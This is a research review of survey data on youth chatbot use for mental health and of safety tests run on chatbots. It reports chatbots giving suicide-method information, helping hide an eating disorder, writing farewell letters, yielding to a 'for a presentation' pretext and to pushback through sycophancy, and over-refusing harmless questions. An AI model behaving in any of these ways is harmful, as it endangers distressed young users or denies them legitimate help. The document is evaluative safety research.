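Of the users, 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician, and some had told both. About 84% had therefore told no trusted adult, while 63.3% had told nobody. It is hard to know how worrying this is. About half of the users are legally adults, and a 20-year-old has no particular reason to tell a parent. McBain and colleagues also know of no study that measures how often young people keep ordinary therapy from their parents, so there is nothing to compare the figure with. Parents are also unaware of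 much chatbot use that has nothing to do with feelings. *How Teens Use and View AI*, a 2026 Pew Research Center report by McClain, Anderson and colleagues, found that 64% of teenagers used chatbots but only about half of parents thought their own teenager did.

### How much use grew

Accounts differ on how long the rise took. The RAND commentary describes it as happening in a single year, and RAND's press release puts the first survey "a year earlier". The second paper dates the first survey to 2024, but the team's report of that survey dates it to February and March 2025, only eight or nine months before the second. If the two surveys were fully comparable, use would have grown faster than the commentators claimed.

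The figure rose by 6.1 percentage points, a 47% increase. Powell gives the increase as 60%, which is the result you get if you first round the two figures to one in eight and one in five.

Chance alone makes the size of the rise very uncertain. A weighted sample is less precise than a simple random sample of the same size, by a factor called the design effect. A design effect of 2, a reasonable assumption for surveys like these, means that 1,000 respondents give only the precision of 500. On that assumption, the 95% interval for the rise runs from about 1.6 to 10.6 points. The rate of use probably rose, but it may have risen only slightly or nearly doubled.

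That interval does not account for the changes the team made between the surveys. The most important was probably adding "stressed" to the question. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), 17-year-old McKenzie Craig asks a chatbot to put her tasks in order when she feels overwhelmed. Before a chemistry test, a 15-year-old kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. Both might well say yes if asked whether they seek advice when stressed, but Craig at least might say no if asked only about feeling sad, angry or nervous. McBain and colleagues acknowledge "slightly different wording" but do not estimate its effect. They also named Character.AI and Meta AI as examples for the first time, which may have reminded some respondents of conversations they would otherwise have left out. The team also stopped using the Ipsos panel.

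The second sample was also older. After weighting, 12- to 14-year-olds made up 20% of it, compared with 30% of the first. The earlier share is the more realistic one, as this group covers three of the ten years of age in the survey. Since older respondents use chatbots more, the change pushed up the overall rate. If the second survey had had the same age mix as the first, its result would have been about 18%, so age accounts for roughly 1 of the 6.1 points. (This calculation takes the rates for the two younger groups from the raw numbers of respondents.)

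When a survey question includes the word "ever", a girl who asked a chatbot for advice once, in 2024, counts as a user in every later survey until she turns 22. The total can therefore keep rising for some time even if the number of new users each month does not.

A better test of growth is the share of young people who ask regularly, and that share did not grow. Neither paper gives the figure, but it follows from multiplying the published percentages:

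- In the first survey, 65.5% of the 13.1% asked at least monthly, which is 8.6% of all young people.
- In the second survey, 42.8% of the 19.2% did so, which is 8.2%.

That is about 3.5 million people in both cases. The share of all young people who had asked, but less than monthly, went from 4.5% to 11.0%, which accounts for the whole rise. This pattern could come from a real spread of casual use or from the new wording, since a question that mentions stress will pick up people with minor worries who ask only occasionally. The samples are too small to rule out a modest rise or fall in regular use, but nothing in them suggests that it rose by half.

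Growth also seems to have been concentrated among minors. The published rates and population totals imply that the share of 12- to 17-year-olds who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice rose from about 8% in the first survey to about 16% in the second. With a design effect of 2, the interval for that rise is roughly 3 to 13 points, and the older age mix explains only about 1 of the 8 points. The rate among 18- to 21-year-olds rose only from 22.2% to 24.1%, but the first survey had just 147 respondents in this group, so the true rate then could have been from about 13% to 32%. The doubling among minors is the best evidence of real growth in these surveys. It gives some support to the commentators who write mainly about teenagers, although about half of all users are still adults.

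### Why other surveys give such different numbers

In other surveys, the share of young people who talk to a chatbot about their feelings ranges from 3% to more than 70%, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

The Pew survey is the closest to RAND's in method. McClain and colleagues surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025, and 12% said they had used a chatbot to get emotional support or advice. The second RAND survey implies a higher figure for minors, roughly 16%. The difference may be partly because a teenager who wants help with a revision timetable would not call it emotional support. Chance could also explain much of the gap, since the interval around RAND's figure runs from about 12% to 20%. The results for young adults are closer. *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a share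 of about 20%, compared with 24.1% of RAND's somewhat younger group, aged 18 to 21, who had asked for advice. The two organisations asked different questions and got similar results, which is good evidence that the RAND figures are about right.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17. Of the 86% who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. That is about 32% of the whole age group, double RAND's rate for minors, even though the sample included younger children. The survey came four months after RAND's, but the difference is probably mainly because "personal problems" is a broad category. A boy who complains to ChatGPT about his brother has discussed a personal problem, whether or not he was upset or wanted advice. RAND's minimum age also leaves out some younger users, since 29% of the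 9- to 12-year-olds who used AI had talked to it about their feelings or personal problems.

The highest figure, and the most misleading, comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, which reported in 2025 that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions at least once. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 that April and May. It gave them a broad definition of AI companions, which Robb, who led the research, has reproduced in his slides. The definition said users could "chat about your day, interests, or anything on your mind" and talk through their feelings. It excluded homework helpers and voice assistants, but someone who had once chatted idly with ChatGPT might reasonably have said yes. The figure therefore doesn't show that most American teenagers had an artificial friend on an app such as Character.AI or Replika, though readers could easily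 conclude that it does.

Pew's figures suggest that many did. A few months later, only 64% of teenagers told Pew that they used chatbots of any kind, and only 9% had used Character.AI. The share using actual companion products must therefore be far below 72%. Common Sense Media's more useful finding is that about a third had used AI companions for social interaction and relationships, which included emotional support along with role-play, romance and conversation practice.

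In October 2026 the same organisation published another survey, of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) summarises it. By age 13, 73% had used a chatbot or companion, and 47% of teenagers used AI in their free time at least weekly. These figures cover use of any kind, so they show how many young people could turn to a chatbot when upset, but not how many do.

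Gallup and Boston Children's Hospital's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The advice could be about anything, including which phone to buy, so the 68% does not measure mental health use. The Jed Foundation surveyed 5,500 school pupils, in a study NPR reported on in October. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots for homework and also for company or in moments of stress, loneliness or anxiety. Because that figure combines several different uses, it does not isolate mental health use either.

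At the low end, Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, reports that nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had turned to chatbots for mental health support. A narrower question is a more likely explanation for this figure than lower AI use in England. Teenagers would count a conversation only if they thought of it as mental health support, and Gallup found that young people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom had similarly limited interest in AI.

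| Source | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandle | Adolescents in England | Mental health support | Nearly 3% |
| McClain and colleagues | Americans aged 13 to 17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | Americans aged 12 to 17 | Advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | About 16% |
| Common Sense Media | Americans aged 9 to 17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | About 32% |
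| Gault | People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Use as a companion | 33% |
| Common Sense Media | Americans aged 13 to 17 | Any use of "AI companions" | 72% |

The Pew and RAND figures are the most relevant to a rule about how chatbots should answer distressed users. A ban on companion chatbots for minors would apply to a much smaller group, unless its definition of companions was as loose as the one in the 2025 survey.

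### In addition to other help, or instead of it

Figueroa's argument for rules depends on the claim that young people turn to chatbots in place of other people. The RAND team did not test this claim, and its results offer only indirect evidence. Among young people who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health, 27.7% had asked chatbots for mental health advice, compared with about 17% of those who had not, based on the published totals. Chatbot users were therefore more likely than non-users to have seen a doctor, which would be surprising if chatbots were generally keeping young people away from professional care. The simplest explanation is that people with more problems seek help from more sources.

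But this comparison does not rule out that chatbots replaced other help for many users. About 30% of users had spoken to a physician in the previous six months, and some of the other roughly 5.7 million might have done so if they had not had a chatbot. The survey also did not measure whether users talked less to their parents or friends. McBain and colleagues note that the share who had asked a chatbot for advice, 19.2%, is close to the 19.8% who receive counselling from a mental health professional. They add that the measures are not equivalent. Someone who asked ChatGPT one question is counted the same way as someone who had a year of therapy.

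In March 2026, Common Sense Media asked more directly whether chatbots are replacing people. Its survey asked respondents whom they would choose to talk to first about their feelings or personal problems. 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and only 5% a chatbot. This is the best survey evidence against the idea that a whole generation is replacing people with chatbots, although children may not do what they say they would when it is late at night and everyone else is asleep.

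Among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, 16% would go to a chatbot first, compared with 2% of those who rated it at 9 or 10. Among those who often felt lonely, 14% would. Of the children who had talked to AI about their feelings, a quarter said they sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people did. Using chatbots in place of people may be a serious problem for a minority who are already struggling, even if it is rare overall. These children would also lose the most from bad advice, and only 48% of the lonely ones who had confided in AI recalled ever getting information from a chatbot about where to find mental health support.

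The 2025 survey does not really conflict with this result. About a third of the teenagers who had used AI companions told Common Sense Media that they had chosen to discuss something important or serious with one instead of with a real person, which would be around a quarter of all teenagers. But a teenager who had done this once could still go to their mother most of the time. In England, according to Sandle, the researchers found that chatbots were supplementing conventional sources of help more than replacing them. Use there was markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people.

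Several surveys also link chatbot use with loneliness or poor mental health. In the March 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than monthly or never. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend. The Jed Foundation found that pupils who turned to AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts.

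All three sets of researchers warned against reading these links as cause and effect. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or something else, such as bullying, may cause both. The first explanation is especially plausible for The Jed Foundation's result, since only pupils who experience distress can turn to AI during it. The psychologist Anne Maheux told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest the influence may run both ways. A one-time survey cannot settle this. Researchers would have to follow the same teenagers for months to see whether changes in chatbot use come before or after changes in loneliness.

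The surveys also offer some hints about dependence. One in five children who used AI told Common Sense Media that it would be somewhat or very hard to go without it for a month, as did 42% of daily users. The question covered every use of AI, so some of them may rely on it for schoolwork rather than emotional support. In the October survey, only 11% of the teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot", and 4% of respondents chose ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. These answers do not suggest that most teenagers are strongly attached to chatbots. However, people can rely heavily on something without enjoying it, and averages would hide a small group of heavily dependent users.

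None of these surveys can show whether the advice was good or harmed anyone. Researchers have to read what chatbots write, in tests or in records of real conversations, to find that out. Yu told Powell that companies had promised to install safeguards, but that there was little empirical evidence on how well they were keeping those promises.

### What teenagers told Figueroa

At Stanford University and Hopelab, Figueroa has held interviews and focus groups with about 50 teenagers to find out why they use AI for emotional and social support. She described the work in her June 2026 essay and in a podcast interview with Health Affairs (2026), recorded on 21 May. Her method suits questions that are hard to answer with a fixed-answer survey, such as what happened the last time a teenager was worried, why he did not go to his mother, and what he thinks he would have done without the chatbot.

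Her interviewees ask AI about anxiety, how to settle family conflicts and what a classmate's text means. The RAND surveys would count most of these everyday requests as seeking mental health advice only if the teenager was upset at the time, which helps explain why surveys with slightly different questions produce such different totals.

The teenagers valued the low cost, the lack of a waiting list and the absence of judgement. Because a chatbot isn't a person, they feel they can tell it something without word reaching anyone they know. One teenager came from a culture that attaches stigma to seeking mental health care. Someone in that position might not see even a free, friendly clinic nearby as an alternative.

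Some interviewees told Figueroa that chatbots gave better advice than people did. She attributes this to personalisation. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can seem to know its user, and teenagers who feel that the people around them do not understand their experiences notice the difference. Similarly, a quarter of children in the Common Sense Media survey sometimes felt better understood by AI. Neither the interviews nor the survey can show whether the advice is better.

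The teenagers also criticised chatbots for telling them what they wanted to hear, and said they would rather be challenged. They worried about what companies might do with the private things they had typed. Several of their complaints bear directly on the proposed rules. They told Figueroa that a crisis protocol needs to do more than give someone the number of the 988 line, because many people will not call it. Figueroa therefore wants chatbots to connect young people directly to a licensed counsellor. Many of the teenagers opposed banning chatbots and wanted safer ones.

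She said their greatest fear was that they or their lonelier friends would become dependent on chatbots. One young person said it would probably be better not to use AI, because then they would get more comfortable speaking about their feelings "instead of being able to hide behind a chatbot". A one-off survey would not detect this possible harm, because each conversation may go well, and the user may rate it as helpful, while she gets less practice at talking to people. Figueroa told Health Affairs that the more teenagers rely on AI when they feel anxious or have to decide something, the less they may turn to others, but she has not measured whether this happens.

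Fifty teenagers are enough to find out what kinds of experience exist, but not how common they are. Neither her essay nor the podcast explains how she recruited them, and people who agree to discuss their use of AI for emotional support probably use it more, or have thought about it more, than others their age. In a focus group, once one member says she worries about depending on a chatbot, the others may agree because it sounds sensible. A boy who says he would otherwise have asked his mother is guessing at what he would have done.

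These limits matter most where Figueroa generalises. She writes that AI is becoming the main source of social and emotional advice for many young people, often in place of human support, and that many of her interviewees say it is becoming the first place they turn with deeply personal questions. The interviews show that some teenagers live like this, but they cannot show that it is typical, and the survey in which only 5% would go to a chatbot first suggests that it is not, at least so far. The next RAND survey could test her claim that AI often replaces human support by asking users whom they would have talked to last time if they had not had a chatbot. If most answered "nobody", chatbots would mainly be filling a gap, but if most named a parent or a friend, Figueroa's case for rules against dependence would be much stronger.

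## Tests of chatbots with scripted questions and simulated teenagers

In the simplest tests, researchers send a chatbot a fixed list of questions, each in a new conversation. In others, a researcher or a second AI system plays a teenager with a backstory and exchanges many messages with the chatbot. Clinicians usually decide beforehand what a good reply should contain, such as a crisis line number, and people or software score the replies against that standard.

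Chatbots respond better than they used to when someone openly says they want to die. They do worse when the danger is only implied or when the teenager argues with the answer, and they often offer sympathy without referring the teenager to anyone who can help. The results from the second half of 2026 matter most for the proposed rules, because developers have since replaced the models used in the earlier tests.

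### Thirty questions about suicide

McBain's team published its test in the journal Psychiatric Services in August 2025. The researchers wrote 30 questions about suicide. Some asked for statistics, some for help with suicidal thoughts, and some for information a person could use to harm themselves. Thirteen psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians rated how risky a direct answer to each question would be, on a five-point scale (Petrova, 2025, *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*). The team then sent each question 100 times to each of three chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Two researchers sorted the 9,000 replies into direct answers, which gave specific information, and indirect ones, which deflected, generalised or refused.

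ChatGPT and Claude always answered the questions that clinicians rated very low risk and never directly answered those rated very high risk, as the clinicians would have wanted. For the questions in between, the ratings made little difference. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reported that ChatGPT directly answered 78% of the high-risk questions, including some about which methods are most lethal, and 73% of the low-risk ones. Claude answered 69% of the high-risk questions.

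Gemini gave direct answers to 20% of the high-risk questions and 25% of the very-low-risk ones, so its caution varied little with the level of risk. ChatGPT often declined to recommend online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, which the clinicians considered a low-risk request. When it referred users to a hotline, it gave an outdated number instead of 988.

However, a direct answer is not always bad. In Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?* (2025), McBain gives the example of a medium-risk question in which a user mentions suicidal thoughts and asks for advice. He thinks a chatbot should reply with sympathy and a hotline number, not an error message. A count of direct answers does not distinguish such a reply from a curt refusal.

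The 9,000 replies came from only 30 questions, each put to three chatbots 100 times. The repetition showed how consistent each chatbot was but did not make the test broader. Only five of the questions were in the high-risk category, so a single question could move a chatbot's score there by up to 20 points. The team ran the test in October 2024 on GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, through cloud services for software developers. A teenager using the ChatGPT app might have had extra safeguards that this set-up left out.

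*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) put the same 30 questions to three later OpenAI models. The table gives the percentage of direct answers in both tests.

| Clinicians' rating | ChatGPT (2024) | Claude (2024) | Gemini (2024) | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low risk | 100 | 100 | 25 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| High risk | 78 | 69 | 20 | 34 | 79 | 56 |
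| Very high risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0.2 |

GPT-5 was much more careful than its 2024 predecessor, but GPT-5.1 lost that improvement. GPT-5.1 also gave direct answers to one of the six most dangerous questions 81% of the time, while GPT-5.2 almost never did. A regulator who had approved GPT-5 would have been wrong to assume that its successor was at least as safe.

Stamatis and colleagues also tested Ash, a purpose-built mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where four of the six authors work. Ash never directly answered a high-risk question, and the researchers present it as the safer system. But it answered only 5% of the very-low-risk questions, even fewer than Gemini. This may not matter much to Ash's users, because a mental health app has less reason than ChatGPT to provide statistics. Still, the result shows that a company could easily improve its chatbot's score on high-risk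 questions by making it refuse nearly every question.

### Chatbots and simulated teenagers in 2025

Other researchers posed as teenagers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT by inventing a 13-year-old who was struggling with self-harm. *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, August 2025) reports that ChatGPT explained how to conceal an eating disorder and wrote a farewell letter to a child's parents. The 2026 review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that 44% of the replies were harmful.

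Stamatis and colleagues tested the later models with the same kind of prompts. On self-harm and suicide, 12% of GPT-5's replies were harmful, compared with 44% of GPT-5.1's and 29% of GPT-5.2's. Claiming that the information was for a presentation, an excuse a teenager could think of without any technical skill, raised GPT-5.1's rate of harmful replies about eating disorders from 58% to 83%.

The most useful study from this period for comparing types of chatbot is *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, by Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025). They tested 25 of the most visited chatbots, 15 of them companions and 10 general-purpose. One researcher played an adolescent in three emergencies, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians then scored the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot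 had produced them.

| Conversations in which the chatbot | General-purpose (30) | Companion (45) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a clinically appropriate response | 83% | 22% |
| Recognised the need for further care | 90% | 40% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 73% | 11% |
| Received the top score for empathy | 93% | 42% |

Companion chatbots did worse even on empathy, their supposed strength. Brewster and colleagues tested each chatbot on each emergency only once, and a second attempt might have gone differently, but the gaps are probably too wide to be due to chance. Fewer than half of the companion chatbots had a published policy on self-harm content, while all ten general-purpose ones did. Only nine of the 25 chatbots had any process for checking age, and the researchers counted entering a date of birth as an age check.

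Chatbots handled indirect language worse than plain statements. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, a small study also from August 2025, tested ten therapy and companion bots with bad ideas from fictional teenagers, such as dropping out of school. The bots endorsed almost a third of the ideas. All ten reacted immediately to explicit talk of suicide, but three supported a depressed girl who said she wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity".

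In November 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab found a similar weakness in the major general-purpose chatbots. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI through teenage accounts and rated all four an "unacceptable" risk for teenagers seeking mental health support. The chatbots had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm, but they missed signs of other conditions. Axios' *Chatbots unsafe for teen mental health support* reports that they tended to look for physical explanations and failed to direct teenagers to professional help they urgently needed. Harrison Dupré's *Fundamentally Unsafe* quotes the finding that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations.

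All of these results are for products from 2025 or earlier. They are still useful as a record of how chatbots fail, and later testers have looked for the same faults.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a set of instructions, filters and settings within ChatGPT, not a separate app. In OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company made several promises that bear on mental health:

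- ChatGPT would switch to the teen version automatically for anyone who gave an age of 13 to 17 or whom its system estimated to be under 18.
- Users would see less harmful material on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders.
- Parents who had linked their account to their child's would receive alerts "in limited high-risk situations", now including eating disorders, and could set Quiet Hours.
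- ChatGPT would remind teenagers to take breaks, and would not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it had feelings.

Common Sense Media had been testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts since July, so it could rerun the same prompts after the launch. It sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the launch. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of its 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October, gives these results for those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

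| Replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these three things | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
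| Asked the user a question | Almost all | 13% |

Common Sense Media concludes that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made. That is correct by its definition, which did not count telling a girl to talk to her mother as a referral. But ChatGPT directed users to a trusted adult more often than before. Some teenagers may find that more useful than a phone number, since Figueroa's interviewees said many people their age would not call 988, though it may be useless to teenagers whose parents are the problem.

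The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could be due to chance. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance because it was concentrated in a few subjects. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression, from 64% to 32% for psychosis, and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm. It rose from 4% to 58% for substance use, and no reply about eating disorders named a hotline in either period. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which called for them. These differences between subjects have no obvious medical explanation.

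Clinical reviewers considered much of the content of the replies sound, and in some areas better than before the launch. ChatGPT refused to help a girl hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother, recognised dangerous physical symptoms and repeatedly told her to see a paediatrician. Replies were about half as long as before, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade on matched prompts.

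The most serious change may be that ChatGPT asked fewer questions about safety. Before the launch, it usually asked the kind of question a doctor would ask on hearing that a teenager had hurt herself, such as whether she was safe now or whether anyone was with her. Afterwards it rarely did, even when a tester wrote that a friend had sent a photograph of an injury, said goodbye and stopped answering. It still invited users to keep chatting.

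#### The dispute over parental alerts

Common Sense Media tested the alerts with more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account. Testers played four teenagers who spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert, though OpenAI's target is to send one within an hour. In weeks of wider testing on older accounts, four alerts arrived. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, within an hour. Common Sense Media inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

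OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson told NPR (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026) that a link between accounts takes several hours to become active and that the testers had not waited long enough. The company told Common Sense Media that the delay was about three hours, and updated its help page to say so after the tests. Tom Siegel, who led the testing, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and had still produced no alerts.

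The objection weakens the inference about account history. The accounts that produced alerts had been in use for weeks, so under either explanation they should do better than new ones. Only the new accounts linked for more than three hours can help show which explanation is correct, and Common Sense Media does not say how many there were. Repeating the test a day after linking would probably answer the question. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who linked the accounts because of a crisis that evening would not have known that the alerts were not yet working.

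Alerts also do not help teenagers whose parents have not linked an account. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, published in response on the day of the launch, Common Sense Media said that parental controls do not help most families because people do not understand or adopt them.

#### Age estimates and friendship

Testers also registered accounts as 19-year-olds but behaved like much younger users. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts on middle school, puberty and summer camp, and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never switched to the teen version. A direct statement of age ought to be the easiest signal to use, though a week is a short time for a system that relies partly on patterns of use, and a real child's account would have months of history. Bonifacic reported that two child safety experts had doubted at the launch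 that age detection would be reliable.

Little had changed on emotional dependence. Common Sense Media ran 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up before and after the launch, and most of ChatGPT's replies were effectively the same. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it validated the friends' concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It reliably refused romance and sexual role-play. Testers saw two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a conversation of more than 150 messages. Of all the tests, this one comes closest to addressing Figueroa's concern. It shows that ChatGPT talks like a friend, but not that this makes teenagers dependent.

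NPR reported that most of the safeguards did not work, while ABC News titled its report *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). ABC's wording is closer to the detailed results. ChatGPT blocked sexual role-play, generally did not provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food, and often gave sound advice. The features meant to bring in another person or to identify that a user was a child did worst.

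The assessment has other weaknesses. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new teen settings may not be responsible for every difference. Common Sense Media did not measure how closely its scorers agreed. According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the institute that did the work takes money from industry, including makers of some of the products it evaluates, but keeps full editorial control.

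### Other tests of 2026 models

Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, found the clearest evidence of improvement. For an evaluation published on 31 August 2026, it simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis, who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded significantly better than older ones to people in obvious crisis.

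They were less reliable when the danger appeared in a request for help with a task. Fried and Mills (2026) report in *AI safety gaps* that most models were too willing to help with fiction about suicide or with farewell notes, even when the user was clearly distressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had obtained a farewell letter from ChatGPT a year earlier, so developers have known about this problem for some time. It is difficult to solve because a teenager may have good reasons to write a story about suicide, and a chatbot that refused every such request would repeat Gemini's mistake.

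Transluce did more than most testers to make its simulated users realistic. AI companies searched a week of their users' chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave it special access to compare their consumer apps with the interfaces that software developers use. Such access makes the results more relevant to real users, but it depends on the companies' goodwill and they could withdraw it.

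In November, researchers at Vals AI and Stanford published *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a chatbot safety test focused on adolescents. They ran 32,555 simulated conversations between 18 chatbots and users aged 13 to 17, and scored the conversations on 22 safety criteria. They varied the teenager's responses in 106 situations to see whether a chatbot that began well would stay safe.

When the simulated teenager pushed back against an answer, chatbots more often overstepped the limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse. Among chatbots without special instructions about teenage users, the failure rate rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, and more than 80% showed this effect. Sycophancy is a plausible cause. A test with one message per conversation would have missed the problem.

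*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported in October on new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, covers what appears to be the same research, a study by the company Scale AI. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised the crisis but failed to make a referral in 35% of test conversations, which the headline misreports as 35% of chatbots. Common Sense Media found a similar problem with ChatGPT, which often gave sound advice but no referral.

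Chatbots built for mental health were not always better. In 2026 Common Sense Media rated Wysa, one of the most popular AI therapy apps available to teenagers, an "unacceptable" risk, partly because it failed to recognise psychiatric emergencies. The organisation's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* also reports that two other apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores during the tests without warning to users. Yet the organisation found that apps designed specifically for teenagers could have a parent or guardian telephoned within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure, which ChatGPT did not do.

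RAND's planned platform for testing new models does not seem to have produced any published results by early December 2026. Meanwhile, OpenAI has released its own test, MentalHealthBench, which it developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and made open for others to use. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) argues that most tests concentrate on emergencies and neglect ordinary conversations about stress or relationships. That criticism is fair, because many young people ask for advice and few of them are in immediate danger. But the test is less reassuring because OpenAI wrote the questions and has the most to gain from a good score.

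### From test failures to real harm

A failed test shows that a product can fail in that way. If ChatGPT does not ask a follow-up question when a simulated girl is in danger, a real girl could get the same reply. But the tests don't measure how often ChatGPT fails real teenagers, because testers choose prompts to expose faults. More than half of Common Sense Media's mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, a higher share than anyone would expect in teenagers' actual conversations. The 26% of prompts without a referral therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT fails 26% of teenagers in crisis, let alone 26% of the 8.2 million young people in the RAND survey.

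Small tests can find common faults but often miss rare ones, so a good score does not prove that a chatbot is safe. A chatbot that handled one in every thousand crisis conversations badly would still have about an 82% chance of getting through 201 test prompts without a failure. With millions of users, that failure rate could matter a great deal.

Testers also have to guess how teenagers write. Stamatis and colleagues describe a real user of Ash who referred to self-harm through a private code of shapes and colours, which researchers would be unlikely to think of putting in a script. Users simulated by AI tend to be too agreeable, which is one reason the pushback in *SAFE-Teen* is valuable.

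McBain told the Harvard Gazette that chatbots should respond differently to several questions about suicide in a row than to a single one, because together the questions can reveal an intention that none of them shows alone. His own test could not examine how chatbots respond to such a series. An hour-long conversation with a tester is closer to real use, but some teenagers talk to a chatbot for months. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*.

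### What the tests imply for legal audits

Scripted tests are good enough to be the basis for a legal minimum. They have found faults that a company could fix and an auditor could recheck, such as missing hotline numbers or alerts that never arrive. The tests' success in practice would depend on several choices that McBain's proposal for government audits leaves open.

Auditors would have to test the app that teenagers use, on ordinary accounts, for long enough to include some arguments. Most researchers use developer interfaces because they are cheap and allow thousands of conversations. *SAFE-Teen* and McBain's team both used them. But alerts to parents and the switch to a teen version exist only in the consumer product, so Common Sense Media had to create accounts and wait to test those features.

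An annual audit would be too infrequent. The results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 show that safety can fall and rise again from one version to the next, and the drop in hotline referrals after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens shows that a safety update can make some things worse. Requiring a test with every major change to the model or its safeguards would make more sense. The law also should not name a particular test. When Stamatis and colleagues tried two older sets of dangerous requests, the GPT-5 models scored close to 100% on both, so those sets were no longer useful for distinguishing a good model from a better one.

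If the exact prompts were public, developers could train a chatbot to pass the tests without making it any safer in other conversations. Regulators could publish the scoring standards and keep the prompts secret. Regulators would also have to mark chatbots down for unnecessary refusals.

Someone must also set the pass mark. Common Sense Media requires a chatbot to recognise at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures because, it says, a single miss can be fatal. That is a reasonable value judgement, but no study shows that 95% is safe and 90% is not. On suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT for Teens named a hotline, a professional or a medical resource 88% of the time, so it failed by seven points. It might have passed if the scorers had also accepted advice to tell a trusted adult. If failing led to fines, companies would contest every such definition.

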